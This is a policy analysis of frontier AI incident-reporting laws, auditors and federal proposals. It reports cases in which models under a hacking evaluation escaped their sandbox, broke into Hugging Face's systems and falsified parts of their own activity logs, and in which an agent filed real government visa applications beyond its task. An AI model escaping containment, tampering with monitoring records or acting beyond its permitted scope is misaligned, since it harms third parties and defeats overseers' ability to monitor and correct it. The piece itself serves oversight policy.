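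A report on the state's form includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use, so the definition isn't limited to released models. But it may exclude some models still in training, because a model counts as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. A model that caused an accident halfway to that figure arguably wouldn't count yet.

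New York and Illinois copied California's four events almost word for word but changed the reporting deadline. From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) will give a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The act passed by the Illinois General Assembly also allows 72 hours, counted from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Both states kept California's 24-hour rule.

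The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. Suppose engineers find logs on a Monday that suggest a model they had lost control of contributed to someone's death, and the company's lawyers take three weeks to confirm it. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only when the lawyers finished, which would make its report due 36 days after the engineers found the logs. In New York or Illinois, the report would be due that Thursday if the logs were enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

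None of the three states asks what caused the incident or what the company has done about it. A short form makes sense for a 72-hour deadline, since the company may not know the cause by then. But later amendments to the report are optional, so officials may never receive a full explanation.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. Developers of general-purpose models rely mainly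 on the code of practice instead.

The code, set out in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A breach arguably needs faster reporting than a death because a cyberattack may still be spreading when the company learns of it, and an early warning could let other organisations protect themselves.

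The developer must report an incident if it thinks its model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm, even if it has not confirmed this. Its first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in them, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. While the incident is unresolved, the developer updates the report at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it sends a final report with an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed.

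The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal compares this with European data breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

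| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must harm have occurred? | Yes, unless the model deceived its developer | As in California | As in California | Yes, but a serious cybersecurity breach has its own deadline |
| What starts the clock? | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
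| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Analysis of the cause | Not required | Not required | Not required | In the final report |

### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal evaluation of their hacking skills escaped the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

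California didn't require a report. At a State Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

This is clearly right for three of the four kinds of incident. OpenAI had lost control of its models, at least for a time, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury. No one reported injuries from stolen or altered weights, or damage close to $1 billion.

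The clause on deception is harder to dismiss. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, although KQED reported that it expressly does. In late August, after Snow had testified, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation in which, according to Mission Local, they found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, in an evaluation that wasn't designed to test for deception.

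The breach would still have to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". California's officials could reasonably argue that models trying to steal the answers to a test fall far short of killing 50 people. But the models had carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control. These are two of the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk, although the damage didn't reach the scale the definition requires. The statute doesn't explain how to measure an increase in risk, so a cautious lawyer might have advised OpenAI to report. The company makes that judgement first, and if it decides against reporting, the state may never learn that it made the decision.

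GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it expressly includes cyberattacks. It doesn't require an injury or a minimum sum in damage, and it makes no exception for evaluations.

Even so, the notification doesn't prove that the law required one. Where the code and the AI Act define a term differently, the Act prevails, and the four outcomes it lists don't include cybersecurity breaches. A company could argue that a breach must be reported only if it also causes serious harm to property, infrastructure or rights. It could also dispute whether the duty covers a model it has not yet released, and KQED reported that one of the models was unreleased. Because a report doesn't count as an admission, a company that is unsure has some reason to file anyway.

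The breach exposed another weakness in both the European and American rules. A developer that monitors its models poorly learns about incidents later, so its reporting deadline is later too. Hugging Face was already dealing with the intrusion before OpenAI's five days began, because OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. New York's wording limits this problem slightly, since the clock can start once the company has enough facts, even if nobody there has drawn the conclusion, but it doesn't help when the company hasn't looked. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local.

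### SB 1047 and OpenAI's amendment

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed the gap on Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required frontier developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple infrastructure, submit to yearly outside audits, and keep the ability to shut their models down. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

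He is probably right. SB 1047 would have required a report when an incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. It listed several ways this could happen, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's technical controls. Both descriptions fit the breach, and neither requires an injury. But OpenAI could have argued that the risk of mass casualties had not demonstrably risen.

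Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was about which models it covered and had little to do with incident reports. He wrote in his veto message that covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. These are fair criticisms, but a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models. His office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

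Eight members of Congress from California had also urged a veto, calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". After the breach, two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they didn't regret urging the veto, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better. SB 1047's yearly audits would have begun in January 2026, about six months before the breach. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought mandatory audits and other safeguards in the bill could have helped prevent incidents like this one.

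OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California on 21 August to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. They would also have to protect their own systems better throughout a model's development.

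California's SB 53 already applies to frontier models that a company is testing or using internally, although much of the coverage described training and evaluation as the gap in the law. The breach fell outside the law mainly because nobody was hurt. OpenAI's wording would help because it includes the word "could", so an incident would not have to cause harm to be reportable.

The proposal is narrow in other respects. It would apply only to a model that endangered both a third party's security and its confidential information, so it would not cover a model that knocked a hospital's computers offline without reading anything, or one that tampered only with its own developer's monitoring. It also calls for monitoring, but the state would learn nothing from this unless the law also required companies to report what they find.

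An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October shows how much the wording could leave out. A model meant to complete a practice copy of a US government form found the real one online when the copy failed to load. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The model bypassed no security and exposed no secrets, so neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's amendment seems to cover the incident. But officials would surely want to know that a model had dealt with a government under the impression that nothing it did was real, or without regard to whether it was.

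### Federal rules and the Moran bill

Anthropic reported the visa applications to the government voluntarily. According to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, no federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors. That rule protects shareholders, and a break-in that badly hurts a small company may not matter to investors in a much larger one.

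Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), several weeks before the Hugging Face breach became public. The bill's seven-day deadline would apply to models that the Commerce Department had designated because their capabilities posed significant risks, and developers could add details after a first report. As the Gladewater Mirror lists them, reportable incidents would include:

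- a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them;
- abilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself;
- other risks, including those from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

None of these incidents has to injure anyone to be reportable. The theft of weights, which California requires companies to report only if it leads to injury, would be reportable at once. The Hugging Face breach would very probably have qualified too, if Commerce had designated the models. That condition might not be met for an unreleased model, because Commerce would first have to know that the model existed.

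The bill also counts abilities as incidents, so a developer might have to file a report because of a test score rather than an event. OpenAI has already judged that Astra reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A developer would presumably have to report a designated model like Astra before it did anything wrong. This would give officials an early warning, but as such abilities became common, developers would file "incident" reports for almost every new model. It would be tidier to put abilities in routine reports and keep the seven-day deadline for things that models or intruders have done.

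The White House moved faster than Congress but less precisely. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said that developers must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. A few days later it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a reporting process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Hoefer expects incident reports to become a building block of AI governance. But an instruction to disclose "incidents" immediately leaves each company to decide what counts as one, which was also the problem in July.

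### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its proposals on 18 September, in a brief by Zaheed Kara. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace AI agents' actions to their source;
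5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbours for early and candid reports;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Tracing agents would have helped Hugging Face, which knew it was under attack before it knew whose models were responsible. It would also help with deadlines, because a developer can hardly be aware of its model's involvement if nobody can identify the model. The rule on preserving data also matters, because when agents can falsify their own logs, investigators need records that the agents can't alter, and a company has to decide to keep those records before anything goes wrong. The European code requires developers to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but none of the state definitions or deadlines guarantees that there will be good evidence to keep.

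Training and internal use are easier to write into law than near misses, but including them would achieve little unless near misses were also included. If California had explicitly added evaluations to its definition but kept the injury requirement, the definition would still have excluded the Hugging Face breach.

Near misses are the hardest of the seven because both the European code and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) define them by what could have happened, which has no natural limit. If a model tries to open a forbidden file and a safeguard stops it, one engineer might see a near miss and another a safeguard working as intended.

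### How aviation gets people to report

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and can't punish anyone. NASA removes the names before adding the reports to a public database, and sends out warnings when it finds a hazard.

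Reporting also protects pilots. The FAA doesn't use the reports to take action against them, except over accidents and crimes. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the agency will normally waive the penalty, even if it learns of the violation from someone else. People have sent in more than two million reports.

This supports GovAI's proposal for safe harbours, but less so the case for making near-miss reports mandatory, because aviation's confidential system is voluntary. American aviation also requires reports of a specific list of events. For example, operators must immediately notify accident investigators of an in-flight fire, or of certain collision warnings that a crew had to obey to avoid a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft. In the collision case, the cockpit equipment has already sounded an alarm, so nobody has to debate whether a collision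 "could have" happened.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour a similar mixture for AI, with mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels might work together.

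AI differs from aviation in several ways. A pilot who reports is protecting a personal licence, which the FAA can promise to spare. An AI engineer has no licence and is more likely to fear the employer. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October would have gained nothing from a waiver of government penalties. AI companies fear lawsuits and lost customers, and an agency can't protect them from those by itself.

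Confidentiality is also much harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. There are thousands of flights a day, so removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who the pilot was. The United States has only about five frontier developers, and in July, removing the names from an account of a model breaking into a well-known AI company would not have hidden who was involved.

Pilots also tend to notice near misses, but an AI developer may find one only by searching the records of thousands of agents, so the number of reports depends on how hard the developer looks. A company with excellent monitoring could look more dangerous than one with almost none, which is another way reporting may discourage testing.

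### How many reports are too many

A broad duty to report near misses could produce more reports than any agency can read. Suppose a developer's agents carry out a million tasks a day in testing and internal use, and attempt something unauthorized in one of every 10,000. That developer would file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year, and five such developers would file 182,500. If each report took an hour to read and an official worked 1,600 hours a year, the agency would need about 114 officials just to read them. They might miss a serious incident among thousands of minor ones, such as blocked attempts to open a file.

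If developers instead had to report only attempts that got past at least one safeguard, and 1% did, the agency would receive 1,825 reports. Nine or ten officials could handle them all, even if each report took one official a full eight-hour day. The figures are invented, but this choice of trigger would save a lot of work with any plausible numbers.

A law could use the same idea to define near misses without asking what might have happened. It could require an individual report whenever a model reaches the internet from an isolated test, enters another organisation's systems without permission or alters the records its developer uses to monitor it, and whenever anyone takes a frontier model's weights. Engineers can establish each of these events from evidence, and each means an important safeguard has already failed. This list would have covered the Hugging Face breach, but probably not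 the visa applications, because the State Department's form was open to the public. A voluntary channel would therefore still be useful for unusual cases.

Large developers could include blocked attempts in the confidential summaries about internal use that they already send California. The European code contains a somewhat similar request, for aggregate data on near misses connected with a serious incident. A sudden rise in the total number of blocked attempts might reveal a problem that no single attempt would, if developers also reported how many tasks their agents performed and what share of those tasks they monitored.

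In 2026, too little reporting was a bigger problem than too much. SB 53 covered none of the intrusions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed, according to Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Legislators can also fix a trigger that is too broad more easily than one that is too narrow, because officials can see which kinds of reports are trivial but have no comparable evidence about incidents that companies never had to report.

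## Who receives the reports, who checks them and what follows

An incident report protects people only if the agency that receives it acts on it. If a developer reports that a model altered its own activity logs during a test, the agency needs staff with enough experience of how companies train and monitor models to understand why that matters. It also needs computers secure enough to store the details, a right to ask for the original logs, and some way to make the company fix the fault.

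### Four receiving agencies

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review every incident report a developer files, and lets it share those reports with the governor, the legislature and federal agencies. The law doesn't let the office inspect a model or order a change. The office deals mostly with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It also houses the state's cybersecurity centre, so it has handled confidential reports of computer intrusions, but judging frontier models is new work.

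New York's office will open inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has required them to report cyberattacks since 2017. The department's experience in getting information from reluctant companies is useful, but the office will still have to hire people who understand AI.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation office, tests frontier models only when developers agree. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a commerce secretary could reorganise or close it. The EU's AI Office is the only one of the four with substantial legal powers over a model.

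| Agency | Expertise | Secure handling | Power to ask questions | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Emergencies and cybersecurity | Reports exempt from public-records requests | None in SB 53 beyond the required reports | None; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York's office | Its department supervises financial companies | Its department already holds banks' confidential records | Can add reporting requirements by rule | Can write rules; the attorney general can seek penalties |
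| EU AI Office | Technical staff, advised by independent scientists | Legal duty to protect trade secrets | Can demand documents and test models | The Commission can restrict or recall a model and fine its developer |
| CAISI | Tests frontier models | Can work with classified information | Only by agreement | None |

In the United States, state agencies have the duty to receive reports, but most of the government's testing experience is in a federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which no law requires developers to answer. If California officials didn't understand a report, they could send it to CAISI, but CAISI couldn't make the developer explain it.

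### Penalties and whistleblowers

Agencies keep incident reports and summaries of internal use confidential, so outsiders can't check them. Companies' honesty in these reports depends on penalties and on employees who know the truth. The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports that companies publish and, from 2027, California's anonymised yearly account of incidents.

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large developers. Marlow, the invented company with $200 million in revenue, would have to report a critical safety incident but would face no penalty under that clause for hiding one. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose this fine for misleading answers to the Commission's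 questions.

These amounts matter because a company can save money by not reporting a flaw. In the earlier example, reporting a flaw cost the company $15 million in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. If hiding it counted as one violation in California, the company would save $14 million even if the state was certain to find out. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, and even a 1% chance of paying it would roughly cancel the saving.

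Violations are more likely to be discovered when employees can report them. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. SB 53 does not extend this protection to employees in other jobs who see the evidence, but California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities.

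In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An engineer there can contact the AI Office directly, and the office can then demand the documents the engineer describes. In California, an engineer's tip may have to contain more of the proof.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give officials up to 30 days' access to models before release. It also called for a framework, which the administration finished in August. A White House official confirmed that the framework existed but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The public therefore doesn't know which models qualify, who tests them, or what officials do if they find a danger and the company still wants to release the model.

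Security is a good reason to keep some of this secret. Frontier models can find old, unnoticed flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power stations. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners in April so that they could strengthen their defences before others had the technology. If officials published the flaws a model had found in its first week of testing, attackers could use them before anyone made repairs. An attacker could also learn from details of biological tests which steps the government considers hardest, and a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass.

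The case for secrecy is much stronger for findings and test questions than for the rules of the scheme. A terrorist gains nothing from learning which agency runs the tests or whether a company must reply to its objections. In American bank supervision, examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, but the laws examiners apply, their manuals and most of their formal enforcement orders are public. This lets citizens judge whether the system is reasonable without seeing any bank's accounts.

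Secret access for government testers adds to a company's own review because the testers don't work for the developer, may know classified facts about weapons, and report to people whom an elected president appointed. If they persuade a company to fix a dangerous model, the public is safer whether or not it hears about it. But the public can see little more of this review than of the company's own. Voters can't reward or punish officials for decisions they don't know about, and under a voluntary scheme the company can ignore the officials anyway.

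Publishing a few facts would change that with almost no harm to security: the framework itself, which models officials examined, how long each examination lasted, and whether the government had unresolved objections at release. Members of Congress with security clearances could see the rest. Even then, access just before release would come too late for accidents during development, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

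### Who may audit in California

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI companies, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. AB 1405 regulates anyone who sells audits of whether an AI company's controls meet state law. SB 813 lets the state give a higher, optional credential to independent verification organisations. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

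Under AB 1405, auditors will have to register with California's Government Operations Agency. They may not take a job if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months after leaving that role before auditing it. Each report must describe the audit's limits and whether the company followed its own safety standards, and auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. An analysis on Mondaq sets out these rules and notes that accountants in good standing with the state's accountancy board automatically meet some of them. However, an accountancy licence doesn't show that someone can test an AI model for hidden behaviour.

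To earn the optional credential under SB 813, an organisation must show that it has the expertise to assess AI risks and choose suitable methods. It must also be independent of the companies it assesses, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law. Once designated, it will report every year on its methods and on any funding relevant to its independence.

Companies get a modest legal benefit from using these bodies. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could cite a thorough audit to show that it took care, but a plaintiff could presumably cite the same audit if the developer had ignored its warnings. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against commissioning one.

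The start dates are spread over two years:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 813 takes effect |
| 1 May 2027 | The agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations |
| During 2027 | The register of auditors opens; Mondaq's analysis gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline |
| 1 January 2029 | Selling or carrying out a covered audit without registering becomes illegal |

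Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, brought some of these deadlines forward by about a year. It also told the agency to consult national experts and send recommendations by 16 November on four stronger measures. The first would place verifiers permanently inside frontier companies, as some bank examiners are at large banks. The second would have verifiers check companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. The third would require a "kill switch", a government-verified way to shut a model down, and the fourth would make incident reports cover losses of control more broadly. Permanent verifiers would have the best chance of catching a decision like OpenAI's restart of its evaluations after the server crash, because they would already be on site.

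### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and divides them into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

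| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | A transparency report with each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published framework; a yearly compliance audit; summaries on internal use; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

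Marlow would count as large under this bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years, though it escapes most of California's law. But a startup with no sales would stay in the lowest tier no matter how much it spent. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not bring an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3 under the bill.

The bill differs from the state laws in several useful ways. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so companies would no longer choose all of the content. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control would count as one even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach would very probably have counted. The bill keeps the states' 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to life.

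Developers that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full version, which California doesn't require. The bill is inconsistent here, because another clause gives officials only a redacted copy of the yearly compliance audit. Penalties would reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that saved $15 million by hiding an incident for a year would risk a $365 million penalty, so a 5% chance of getting caught would be enough to make the expected penalty larger than the savings.

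The yearly audit, similar to Illinois's, would check whether a large developer had followed its framework. For very large developers, a licensed verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier could see unredacted records, use the company's systems and speak to its staff. It would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time so that managers could not soften them first. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The company would also have to publish a redacted copy of the assessment, and officials who thought it had removed too much could ask the Under Secretary to rule.

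The verifier's standard would be "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike any standard set by an internal safety board, this one would come from Congress. But it may permit a lot of risk. Suppose a model had expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $50 billion, so the model could pass, although many people would refuse a 1% chance of such a disaster. The damage might also fall on people who received none of the benefits. The bill sets no maximum probability, and verifiers would propose their own methods for the Under Secretary to approve.

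Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would receive the reports and license the verifiers. The bill gives CAISI no role, though the Under Secretary could choose to hire its staff or use its tests.

### From the June draft to December 2026

News coverage often confuses the bill with an earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft ran to nearly 270 pages and also covered research funding, teacher training and workforce programmes. It would have written CAISI into law, given it $100 million a year, and had it receive incident reports and license the verifiers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Saxena reported in September that the sponsors had split up the draft so that each part could go to the right committee, and that the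 rules on catastrophic risk went into the FRONTIER Act.

| | June discussion draft | H.R. 9925, introduced 23 July | Trahan's outline, 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run the system | CAISI | An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | An Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department |
| State laws | Displaced for three years | Displaced with no end date | Stronger state laws survive |
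| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision | Full text not yet published |

The July bill's lack of whistleblower protection is a weakness. A verifier could insist on interviewing an engineer, but the bill would not stop the company from punishing that engineer for a frank answer.

In December 2026 the FRONTIER Act was still a proposal. The House had referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. Instead, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that Trahan began rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him because he hasn't accepted the changes. The new version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early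 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses.

### Federal law and state law

Preemption has caused more argument than the duties themselves. The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering openness about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive.

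The bill would leave two gaps. First, it sets no delay for preempting state rules, but it would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set up incident reporting and companies up to a year to publish federal frameworks. For the first few months, developers might not have to report incidents to anyone in the United States. Second, the ban on state incident rules covers any AI model, while the federal duties cover only frontier models. A state could not require accident reports from the maker of a small model that designs proteins, and the federal government would not require them either.

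Supporters of a single standard reasonably object to duplication. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued on 1 December that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is stronger for AI law in general than for these three statutes, which are nearly identical and apply only to companies that can afford 10^26 computing operations. The association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, based on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

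At the same event Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, attacked the June draft's three-year ban on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more to the July bill, whose ban would last until Congress repealed it.

Trahan's November outline would make federal law a floor, so states could demand more but not less. This removes the danger that Congress will replace strong state laws with a weak federal one, but courts would have to decide which laws are stronger. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only after an injury, while federal law allowed 72 hours and covered near misses, so each would protect people better in some cases. A floor also wouldn't give companies the single form that would save them the most work.

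The Trump administration has tried to limit state laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

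### Auditors whom developers pay

Illinois's audits, California's verifiers and the FRONTIER Act all leave the developer to choose and pay the organisation that checks it. This seems to repeat the problem with internal boards. A verifier knows, without being threatened, that it may lose the contract if it fails a company's framework, and with roughly five frontier developers in the country, losing one client could mean losing a fifth of the market.

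There is good evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can corrupt audits, and that changing this arrangement helps. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared these audits with independent measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

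Measuring smoke is simpler than judging a safety framework, so the same changes might achieve less with AI. An honest verifier could be wrong about a model in ways that a second visit wouldn't reveal. But the experiment suggests that legislators should worry most about who selects the auditor and who pays the fee. Rules against shared investments or bonuses for a favourable result, like those in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit, don't address the auditor's hope of being hired again.

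The FRONTIER Act would partly address this problem. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings, much as the inspectors in Gujarat repeated measurements. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved inadequately protected. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this system, expects competition among accountable verifiers to improve their methods. This will happen only if verifiers fear losing their licence more than losing a client. Otherwise, developers would have reason to shop for the most lenient verifier.

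The bill also weakens another incentive for care. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors may fear that no one would enter the business if one mistake could bring billions of dollars in claims. That is plausible, but a cap on damages would have kept some of the incentive. A simple improvement would be for the Under Secretary to collect fees from developers, as the bill already provides for registration, and assign each developer a verifier for a fixed term.

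### What authorities can do after a report

Most state officials can do little with a worrying report except pass it on or ask the attorney general to sue. A lawsuit can punish a company for breaking its framework, but it is slow when a model is already causing harm, and it may fail if the framework permitted the release.

The FRONTIER Act would add an emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then order a suspension. A first order would last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after looking at the facts again. Congress would receive each order within three days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million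 a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

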